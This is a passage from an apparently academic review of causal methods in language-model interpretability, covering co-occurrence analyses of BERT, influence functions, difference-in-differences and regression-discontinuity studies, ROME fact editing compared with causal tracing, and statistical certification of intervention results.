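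- Exact match: the model repeats the object of a sentence that it saw word for word in training.
- Pattern-object co-occurrence: it picks the object that most often appears with the wording "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- Subject-object co-occurrence: it picks the object that most often appears with the subject, whatever the sentence says about them. For Obama, that is Chicago.

They drew a causal graph of the whole process to decide what to hold fixed. In the graph, facts about the world determine how often two names appear together (their joint count). The facts, joint counts and available wordings determine which sentences the corpus contains. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and the prompt produce the prediction. Under this graph, testing exact match requires holding fixed the fact, the wording and the joint count. Testing the second hypothesis requires holding fixed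 whether the full sentence occurs in the corpus, and testing the third requires holding fixed the joint count.

Elazar and colleagues then matched each treated case with a similar untreated one and measured how often the model predicted the object in question.

| Hypothesis | Treated case | Matched untreated case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A fact in a wording that occurs in the corpus | The same fact in a wording that doesn't |
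| Pattern-object | The most frequent object for the wording | The next most frequent object, with the same subject and wording |
| Subject-object | The most frequent object for the subject | The next most frequent object, with the same subject and wording |

The third hypothesis is hard to test with true facts alone, because France is both the country that appears most often with Paris and the correct answer to "Paris is the capital of ___". Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote 194 anti-patterns, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___", which call for the same type of answer as the original prompt but probably a different one. If a model answers "France" to both, the change in wording didn't affect its answer.

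They tested 32 models: two sizes of BERT, 25 copies of BERT with different random seeds, four sizes of ALBERT (a BERT-like model that shares weights between layers), and a RoBERTa that they trained themselves because the original's data are not public. The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
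| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT (mean) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT (range) | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

A model that always gave the correct object would score at most 1.62 on any of the three effects, so factual knowledge doesn't explain them. Untrained networks scored close to zero on exact match and subject-object co-occurrence. On pattern-object co-occurrence they ranged from −3.52 to 3.58, so ALBERT-base's 3.10 is hard to distinguish from noise. The averages also combine relations with very different effects. In the 25 copies of BERT, the subject-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals and almost zero for occupations.

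Elazar and colleagues conclude that 18.54% of BERT-base's predictions depend on which object appears most often with the subject. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that the model predicts this object more often than the runner-up, by 18.54 percentage points. Both objects come from one unedited corpus, so the figure doesn't directly measure how many answers would change if the corpus were edited to make the runner-up more frequent. The adjustment for joint counts is also coarse. Paris appears with France 31,535 times and with Germany 3,042 times, but the analysis puts every count above 1,000 in the same group.

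### The confounder nobody recorded

The estimate assumes that no confounder is missing, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. In the invented case, a researcher who hadn't recorded how common the subjects were would report an effect of 0.40, and nothing in the remaining data would reveal the error. The close agreement among the 25 copies of BERT wouldn't reveal it either, because they all learned from the same corpus, so a missing confounder would bias all 25 results in the same way.

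A sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a confounder would have to be. If it is either present or absent and simply adds to the outcome, then

bias = its effect on the outcome × the difference in its frequency between treated and untreated cases

Common subjects raise accuracy by 0.5, and their share is 0.6 higher among the treated questions, so the bias is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is the gap between 0.40 and 0.10. By the same rule, a hidden variable as unevenly distributed as this one would have to change BERT-base's predictions by 31 points to account for the whole subject-object effect. That would be a large effect, but some relations in the study show larger ones. Elazar and colleagues left such an analysis to future work. Retraining experiments have since provided evidence that co-occurrence has a causal role in another model, OLMo 2, though it is not the only source of that model's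 facts.

### Influence functions

An influence function asks how the loss on a test sentence would change if one particular training example had been missing. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training example, q the gradient of the loss on the test sentence, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a corpus of N examples,

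change in test loss ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹g

At the end of training, the gradients of the training examples' losses cancel out. Removing one example upsets this balance and moves the weights by about (1/N)H⁻¹g, where N is the number of training examples, H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and g is the gradient of the removed example's loss. The dot product of this movement with q, the gradient of the test loss, estimates the change in test loss.

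Suppose a model has one weight w, the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², and the examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets w to their mean, 3. For the example 6, g is 3 − 6 = −3. H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example lowers w by 1, to 2. Retraining without it gives 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The predicted change is too small because the formula extrapolates from a tiny reduction in how much the example counts in the training loss. The true change here is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, so the error would be negligible with millions of examples.

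The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which causes more problems in neural networks. In the two-weight network, the loss is flat along the line where the weights sum to 1, so H has no inverse. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train networks all the way to a minimum. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, but this changes what the formula estimates. Dai and colleagues interpret the result as how the trained model would respond if a sentence were given slightly more weight, not as a prediction of retraining without that sentence.

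H is also far too large to compute. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and therefore a trillion second derivatives. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid computing H. GradSim ignores H and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar replaces H with statistics of compressed gradients. K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. For the layer above, each of these would have a million entries. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC.

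### How well the estimates predict retraining

The most direct way to check these estimates is to retrain the model on many subsets of the training data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score. The researcher predicts the output for each subset by adding up the estimated effects of its examples, then computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' outputs. A score of 1 means the predictions rank the subsets correctly.

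Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed different random 1% subsets from the training data and compared the estimated effects with the results of retraining. The estimates of existing methods had a correlation of 0.25 with those results for ResNet-9, an image classifier, and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B, trained on instructions. MAGIC reached 0.96 and 0.97. It calculates the gradient of the final output through every step of the training run, with the seed and the order of the data fixed, so it doesn't need H or a minimum. Small changes in the data must have smooth effects on the result, though, which can require a modified training procedure. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the method also takes a lot of compute to study many predictions one by one.

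A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing random subsets of the training data may still be wrong about deliberately chosen subsets. If two documents state the same fact, for example, the model's behavior may change only when both are removed. A random 1% subset contains both documents only about once in 10,000 draws, so tests on random subsets rarely include this case.

Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested whether influence scores identify the sentences that taught a model a particular property. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing that property. For each test item that only the model trained on the full corpus got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the property.

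| Property | Share of the top ten (best method) |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% |
| Negation with words like "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained mostly on public-domain text | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. But for "himself" and "herself", BM25, which searches for shared words, found the right kind of sentence every time. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because the method rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text.

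The low scores for facts may be partly due to chance differences in training, not only to the influence functions. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 points, or about 100 of 3,221 facts. Yet Sindlinger and colleagues count 261 facts that only the full model knew, so the model trained without those sentences must have known about 160 facts that the full model didn't. They attribute such gains to the disappearance of competing answers. But they also trained with a single seed and ordered the data differently for the two models, so some of the 261 facts may have differed by chance. No method could trace those differences to the removed sentences.

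### Searching for indirect evidence

Many of the influential sentences in that study lacked the property but contained something related to it. Dai and colleagues looked for such sentences systematically. In the earlier experiments on constructions like "a beautiful five days", researchers had to guess which other sentences helped. Dai and colleagues let influence scores choose the sentences, then retrained without them:

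1. They trained five reference models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their initial weights.
2. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they took pairs of a correct and an incorrect sentence and used EK-FAC to rank all training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for the correct one.
3. They filtered out the sentences that contained the phenomenon itself and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.
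4. They removed these, retrained from the same initial weights with the remaining data in the same order, and tested the new model on pairs that had played no part in the ranking.

One control removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Another removed the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, as measured by BM25. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the phenomena, averaged over the five models.

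| Phenomenon | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| "The dress crumples", not "the dresses crumples" | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "even Bill" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "More than five forks" after "no man", not "at least five" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
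| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "criticized Karen" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every phenomenon in every model. Averaged over the models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon in question but only 0.3 on the others. The ranking therefore finds sentences that matter for the chosen test, even though the models violate the assumptions of the formula used to compute it.

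It is less certain whether those sentences are evidence for a grammatical *rule*. A model that had only lost its knowledge would score about 50%, because it would be choosing between two sentences at random. The retrained models scored 6.3%, so they nearly always preferred the wrong sentence. The corpus probably contains many sentences that push the preference slightly one way or the other, and the procedure removed only those that pushed towards the right answer. The procedure might shift an arbitrary preference just as well, which researchers could test with pairs of equally grammatical sentences. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for poorly learned phenomena, the removal may have changed only the models' preferences about the fixed templates used to generate the test pairs.

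The content of the sentences is better evidence. They partly met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for pairs in which a relative clause separates "themselves" from its subject. But some of the indirect evidence differed from direct evidence only in vocabulary. The filter for "this sketch" removed only sentences with nouns on the benchmark's list, so a sentence with "those products" stayed in.

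For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that direct evidence matters less, because they chose those sentences at random rather than by influence, and for one phenomenon they left 87% of the sentences containing it in the corpus.

### Natural experiments in training

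Ordinary training sometimes assigns a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome, creating what economists call a natural experiment. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used one to measure memorisation, which they define as how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict it. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints and the order of the training data.

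The method, difference-in-differences, compares how the scores of two groups change:

effect = (trained texts after − before) − (held-out texts after − before)

Suppose the average log-probability of some texts rises from −100 to −92 while the model trains on them, and that of held-out texts rises from −104 to −99 over the same period. The effect is 8 − 5 = 3. Comparing only the final values would give 7, but a gap of 4 existed before the model had seen either group.

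In place of an intervention, this method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the first group of texts, their scores would have changed by the same amount, on average, as those of the held-out group. Random shuffling makes this plausible, because chance determined when the model saw each text. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens, which needs little justification.

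Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. In the others, the effect faded and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on a text. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the texts seen last. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this is because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was low by then, so later updates overwrote less. But the learning rate followed a fixed schedule, so it changed along with a text's position in training, and separating their effects would require retraining with a different schedule. The estimates are also averages over all texts from a stretch of 1,000 steps, so they do not measure memorisation of any single document.

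*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) examines how the step that turns the corpus into tokens affects a model, for example whether the model gives "hello" a higher probability if the word is a single token than if it is split into "he" and "llo". Comparing single-token words with all others would be misleading, because the vocabulary favours frequent words. A fairer comparison is possible near the vocabulary's cutoff. Common tokenisers add tokens one at a time in a fixed order and stop at a number the developer chose in advance, such as 32,000, so the last tokens added differ little from the first ones left out.

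Regression discontinuity uses this cutoff. Lesci and colleagues fitted

average log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × (1 if in the vocabulary, otherwise 0)

to tokens within a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, where f is a smooth function and ψ is the jump. Here the replacement for the intervention is continuity, the assumption that without the difference in tokenisation, log-probability would change smoothly with rank across the cutoff. Anything else that changed abruptly at the same rank would invalidate the estimate.

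In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 just outside. This difference of 2.88 means the probability was about 17 times as high inside. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The estimates were unstable with windows smaller than 500 tokens but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. Strictly, the estimates apply only to tokens near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues think the effect extends further, because log-probability hardly changed with rank on either side. The design can't confirm this for very frequent words, because every ordinary tokeniser includes them.

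## Whether different interventions support the same conclusion

When two kinds of intervention point to the same cause, the conclusion is more reliable than one based on either alone, because their weaknesses usually differ. But both have to address the same question, and researchers have sometimes assumed that they do without checking. In the best-studied case, causal tracing suggested that GPT models recall facts in the MLPs of certain middle layers. If those layers store a fact, editing their weights seems a natural way to change it.

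### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one layer. An MLP first turns its input into a vector k of neuron activations, then multiplies k by a matrix W to get its output. ROME treats W as a memory, with k as the key for a subject and Wk as the value stored under that key. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers took three steps:

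1. They ran the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaged the activations at the last token of the name. This gave the key k\*.
2. They used gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discouraged changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. They replaced W with

W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

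The matrix C records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the key now retrieves the new value. Among all the matrices that do this, the formula gives the one that least changes the outputs for the sampled keys.

Suppose W is (2, 1) and k\* is (1, 1), so the output is 3, and v\* is 5. If C is the identity matrix, the edit adds 1 to both weights. If the first neuron is usually more active, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the edit adds 0.4 to the first weight and 1.6 to the second. The output for another subject with the key (1, 0) then rises by 0.4 instead of 1.

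Meng and colleagues wrote 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is located in" does not change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which takes a second edit.

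Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalised best at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found its largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the layers where tracing found large effects store the facts.

### Traced layers and editable layers

That comparison used averages over many facts, which can agree even if the trace of a particular fact gives no clue about where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. They measured the success of an edit as

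(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly *harder* to edit (r = −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages overstate the result, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured success on reworded prompts and on similar subjects, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

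They then tried to make editing more like tracing. Instead of inserting a false answer, they erased the true one, made it more probable, or made the model give the answer it had produced when noise was added to the subject. In another version, called fact forcing, they added the same noise to the subject as in tracing and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Across all these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in editing success. The relationship was clearest in fact forcing, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

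Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work on more models, where the choice of layer to edit again predicted editing success better than tracing did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, the average tracing effect correlated almost perfectly with editing success (ρ = 0.98). The correlation was weak in Dream (ρ = 0.33) because edits kept working far beyond the traced layers. Tracing, gradients and ablation gave nearly the same locations in both models, so a poor choice of tracing method doesn't explain the difference.

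*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three by default, scoring 75.0% against 70.9% on the hardest test of generalisation. The last layers are a weak baseline, however, because ROME also did worst at the end of the network. Tracing may therefore help to find a suitable region on average without helping to choose a layer for a given fact.

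### Different questions or a coarse measure

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact, whereas editing tests where a change in the weights can alter the model's answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer may override what several others contribute.

In the two-weight network with weights (1, 0), the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. All of that comes from h₁, so setting h₂ to zero changes nothing. But raising w₂ from 0 to 2 changes the output to 3, just as raising w₁ from 1 to 3 does, even though h₂ contributed nothing to the original output. The two edits differ on the input (1, 0), where changing w₁ gives 3 and changing w₂ leaves the output at 1. Success on the input used for the edit therefore can't show which component produced the original answer, and edits that succeed equally there may generalise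 differently.

The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described are one specific way in which such an override could work.

Another possibility is that tracing is too coarse to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a tool that traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, the layer moved from 18 to 14. If the result depends this much on wording, it can't predict much about editing, even if the fact has a fixed location. These are only two facts, however, and Hase and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they kept only the facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and edited all of those layers, the results hardly changed.

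Both explanations may be partly right. Imprecise tracing would weaken the claim that a given fact lies outside the layers ROME edits, but it wouldn't make tracing a better guide to editing.

### Successful edits at random places

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited component represents the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using questions about common misconceptions and Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They added a steering vector to each of the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished truthful from false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Steering randomly chosen heads worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect.

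This comparison seems to confirm that the 16 heads are special. But the steering vectors came from the same activations as the choice of heads, so a head that the probe had rejected may simply have received a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edit adds

(a·o) b

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, b is a trained vector that can change only the chosen heads, and a is a trained vector that sets the strength of the change.

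A trained edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as a trained edit to all the heads, but a trained edit to 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective alone, none of which had high probe accuracy.

The single-head result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the strength a·o depends on every head in the layer, so an edit that writes through one head can still use information from the others. This doesn't restore support for the claim about the original 16 heads, since random sets worked too. An edit can succeed because later layers respond to what it adds, even if the head doesn't normally supply that information.

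The first comparison still has some value because its steering vectors reflected differences in the model's own activity, whereas a trained edit can add anything that produces the desired result. The comparison therefore comes closer to testing what the heads ordinarily do, provided that the random heads didn't fail because their vectors were noisy. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions after training, but Wang and Veitch don't regard this as rigorous evidence of location.

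### Comparing estimates with retraining

Two studies of training data gave compatible evidence that the co-occurrence of two names influences a model's answers. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues only estimated this influence for BERT-base, using an unedited corpus. Nadkarni and colleagues found it in OLMo 2 by replacing documents that contained both names and retraining the model.

The agreement supports the conclusion because the two methods can go wrong in different ways. An unrecorded confounder could produce the effect estimated for BERT, but it couldn't make OLMo 2's accuracy fall when researchers replace documents and hold the rest of training fixed. Replacing documents also removes their other content, which may explain part of the drop in OLMo 2 but doesn't affect the estimate for BERT.

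The sizes of the effects can't be compared. The BERT-base estimate measures how often the model prefers one name to another, whether or not either is correct, while the retraining experiment measured correct answers. That experiment also changed only a few hundred steps of training, while the BERT-base estimate covers the whole corpus. If one effect were twice the other, the gap could come from differences in the models, the questions or the amount of data changed, or from an error in the adjustment. To check the adjustment, researchers would have to use it to predict the effect of a particular edit to OLMo 2's corpus, then make the edit and retrain the model.

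It is harder still to check an experiment on the training data against one on the activations, even in the same model. Kallini and colleagues used both in their study of misplaced markers. Retraining showed how quickly the models learned a rule, and patching showed how the finished models applied it, so neither result could have confirmed or refuted the other.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

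Joshi and colleagues argue that many such disagreements would disappear if researchers stated three things. The first is the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer the question. The second is the *intervention class*, the set of changes the claim is about. The third is the *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

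The table applies this scheme to three of the experiments above.

| Experiment | Quantity | Interventions | Explanations it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Recovered probability of the right answer | Restoring clean activations after adding noise | The layer recalls the fact, or it passes on what earlier layers recalled |
| ROME | Increase in the probability of a new answer | Rank-one changes to one layer's weights | The layer held the old fact, or it can override other layers |
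| Replacing documents with both names | Change in accuracy on the facts concerned | Replacing them with unrelated documents and retraining | The model learned from statements of the fact, or from other content in the same documents |

Tracing and editing measure different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other. They conflict only if we interpret both as claims about where the model "stores" the fact, because "stores" can refer to either quantity.

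Joshi and colleagues also list claims that common methods invite but don't support:

| Method | Claim it invites | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model computes with this concept | The concept is decodable from the activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own unique set of concepts | The features are one sparse way to reconstruct the activations |
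| Automatic description of a feature | The feature represents the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active |
| Circuit ablation | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | This ablation changes the output on the tested prompts |
| Activation patching | This is *the* mechanism | Changing these components is enough to shift the output on average |
| Steering vector | The model represents honesty here | Adding this vector changes how honest the output is |

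To show that a model uses a decodable concept, a researcher can intervene on that concept, as amnesic probing does. With a sparse autoencoder, more interventions of the same kind may not identify a single set of features, because several sets can reconstruct the activations about equally well. The researcher needs either different data, such as pairs of inputs in which the sentiment changes but the topic does not, or an added assumption that rules out the other sets.

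In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. For example, papers often described patching results with phrases like "encodes" or "the circuit". Most papers didn't define the quantity they were claiming, so the team rated such words by their usual meaning. Many authors may have meant only what they had shown, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false conclusions.

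In *What's Your Use Case?*, Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) similarly propose dividing the aim of a mechanistic explanation into separate claims and evaluating each with its own method.

### Judging a method by its use

Some researchers think interpretability doesn't need such precise claims. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, set out by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, that researchers should choose practical tasks that would indicate progress towards their ultimate goal and judge a method by its results on those tasks. On this view, it matters much less whether the method's features are the true ones or reconstruct the activations accurately.

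ROME supports the pragmatists' view because it replaced facts effectively, even though tracing turned out to be a poor way to choose which layer to edit. Someone who only wants to edit facts can try several layers, test each edit on reworded prompts and similar subjects, and keep the layer that works best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* did roughly this, choosing where to edit by measuring the results directly.

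Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is useful only if it carries over to other cases. They cite edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt, and probes that failed on new kinds of data. A claim about why a method works can help predict when it will stop working. But they admit that nobody has yet tested whether their framework predicts such failures in advance.

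How much a researcher needs to know depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require knowing which subspace contains a group of related concepts, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual concepts. Monitoring requires knowing whether other parts of the model can affect the same behavior. If a developer tried to detect untruthful answers by watching the 16 heads that Wang and Veitch selected, the monitor could miss some, because changes elsewhere can also alter truthfulness. A pragmatic test would have to include such changes, and the developer would think to include them only after asking whether truthfulness can be altered without changing those heads.

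### Guarantees about an average

Researchers have to estimate even a well-defined quantity from a limited number of runs. They often report a single average, sometimes after watching the results come in and stopping when they look convincing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers statistical guarantees that remain valid when researchers stop this way.

The method requires a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score Y between 0 and 1. The claim is then about the average

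θ = E[Y(input, intervention)]

over both distributions. If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, the measured average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.030. It no longer holds if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% error among all possible stopping points, which widens the margin to 0.070.

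A second method gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the average, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is a bet chosen before seeing Y. If m is correct, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m against which the gambler reaches 20.

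Asiaee applied the betting method and the simpler method to GPT-2 small on the task of naming a recipient, restoring between 3 and 13 attention heads from clean prompts. Average recovery was 0.96 to 0.97 for every set of heads. After 2,000 runs, the betting method's margin was about 0.005. The betting method needed 102 runs to certify that restoring 13 heads recovers at least 90% on average, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

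A researcher can also oversample the interventions most likely to reveal failures, then reweight the scores to avoid biasing the result. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution but 40% of the actual tests, the researcher gives each of its scores a quarter of the usual weight. In an experiment on digit recognition, this targeted sampling was better at finding failures, but it roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify an accurate explanation.

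The same experiment shows how much the guarantee depends on the chosen interventions. Asiaee reduced a layer from 512 neurons to the 256 whose activations varied most, then compared the smaller network with the original while swapping neuron activations between images. When each neuron's activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer in 99.0% of cases. With a 50% chance, they agreed in only 68.9%, so neither figure alone measures how accurately the smaller network explains the original.

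A patch can also have a certified average recovery of 0.95 and still fail completely on 5% of the prompts. Because recovery scores above 1 count as 1, a patch that overshoots the normal output gets the same score as one that restores it. If a researcher tests many circuits and reports the best, the guarantee needs a further correction for the number tested.

Asiaee stresses that the method addresses estimation, not whether the explanation captures the causal structure. The sets of 3 and 13 heads both passed the 90% threshold, so passing it doesn't establish which set is the mechanism. Similarly, a researcher could validly certify that a trained edit to one random head makes Alpaca-7B more truthful, but more runs wouldn't provide evidence that the model normally represents truthfulness in that head.
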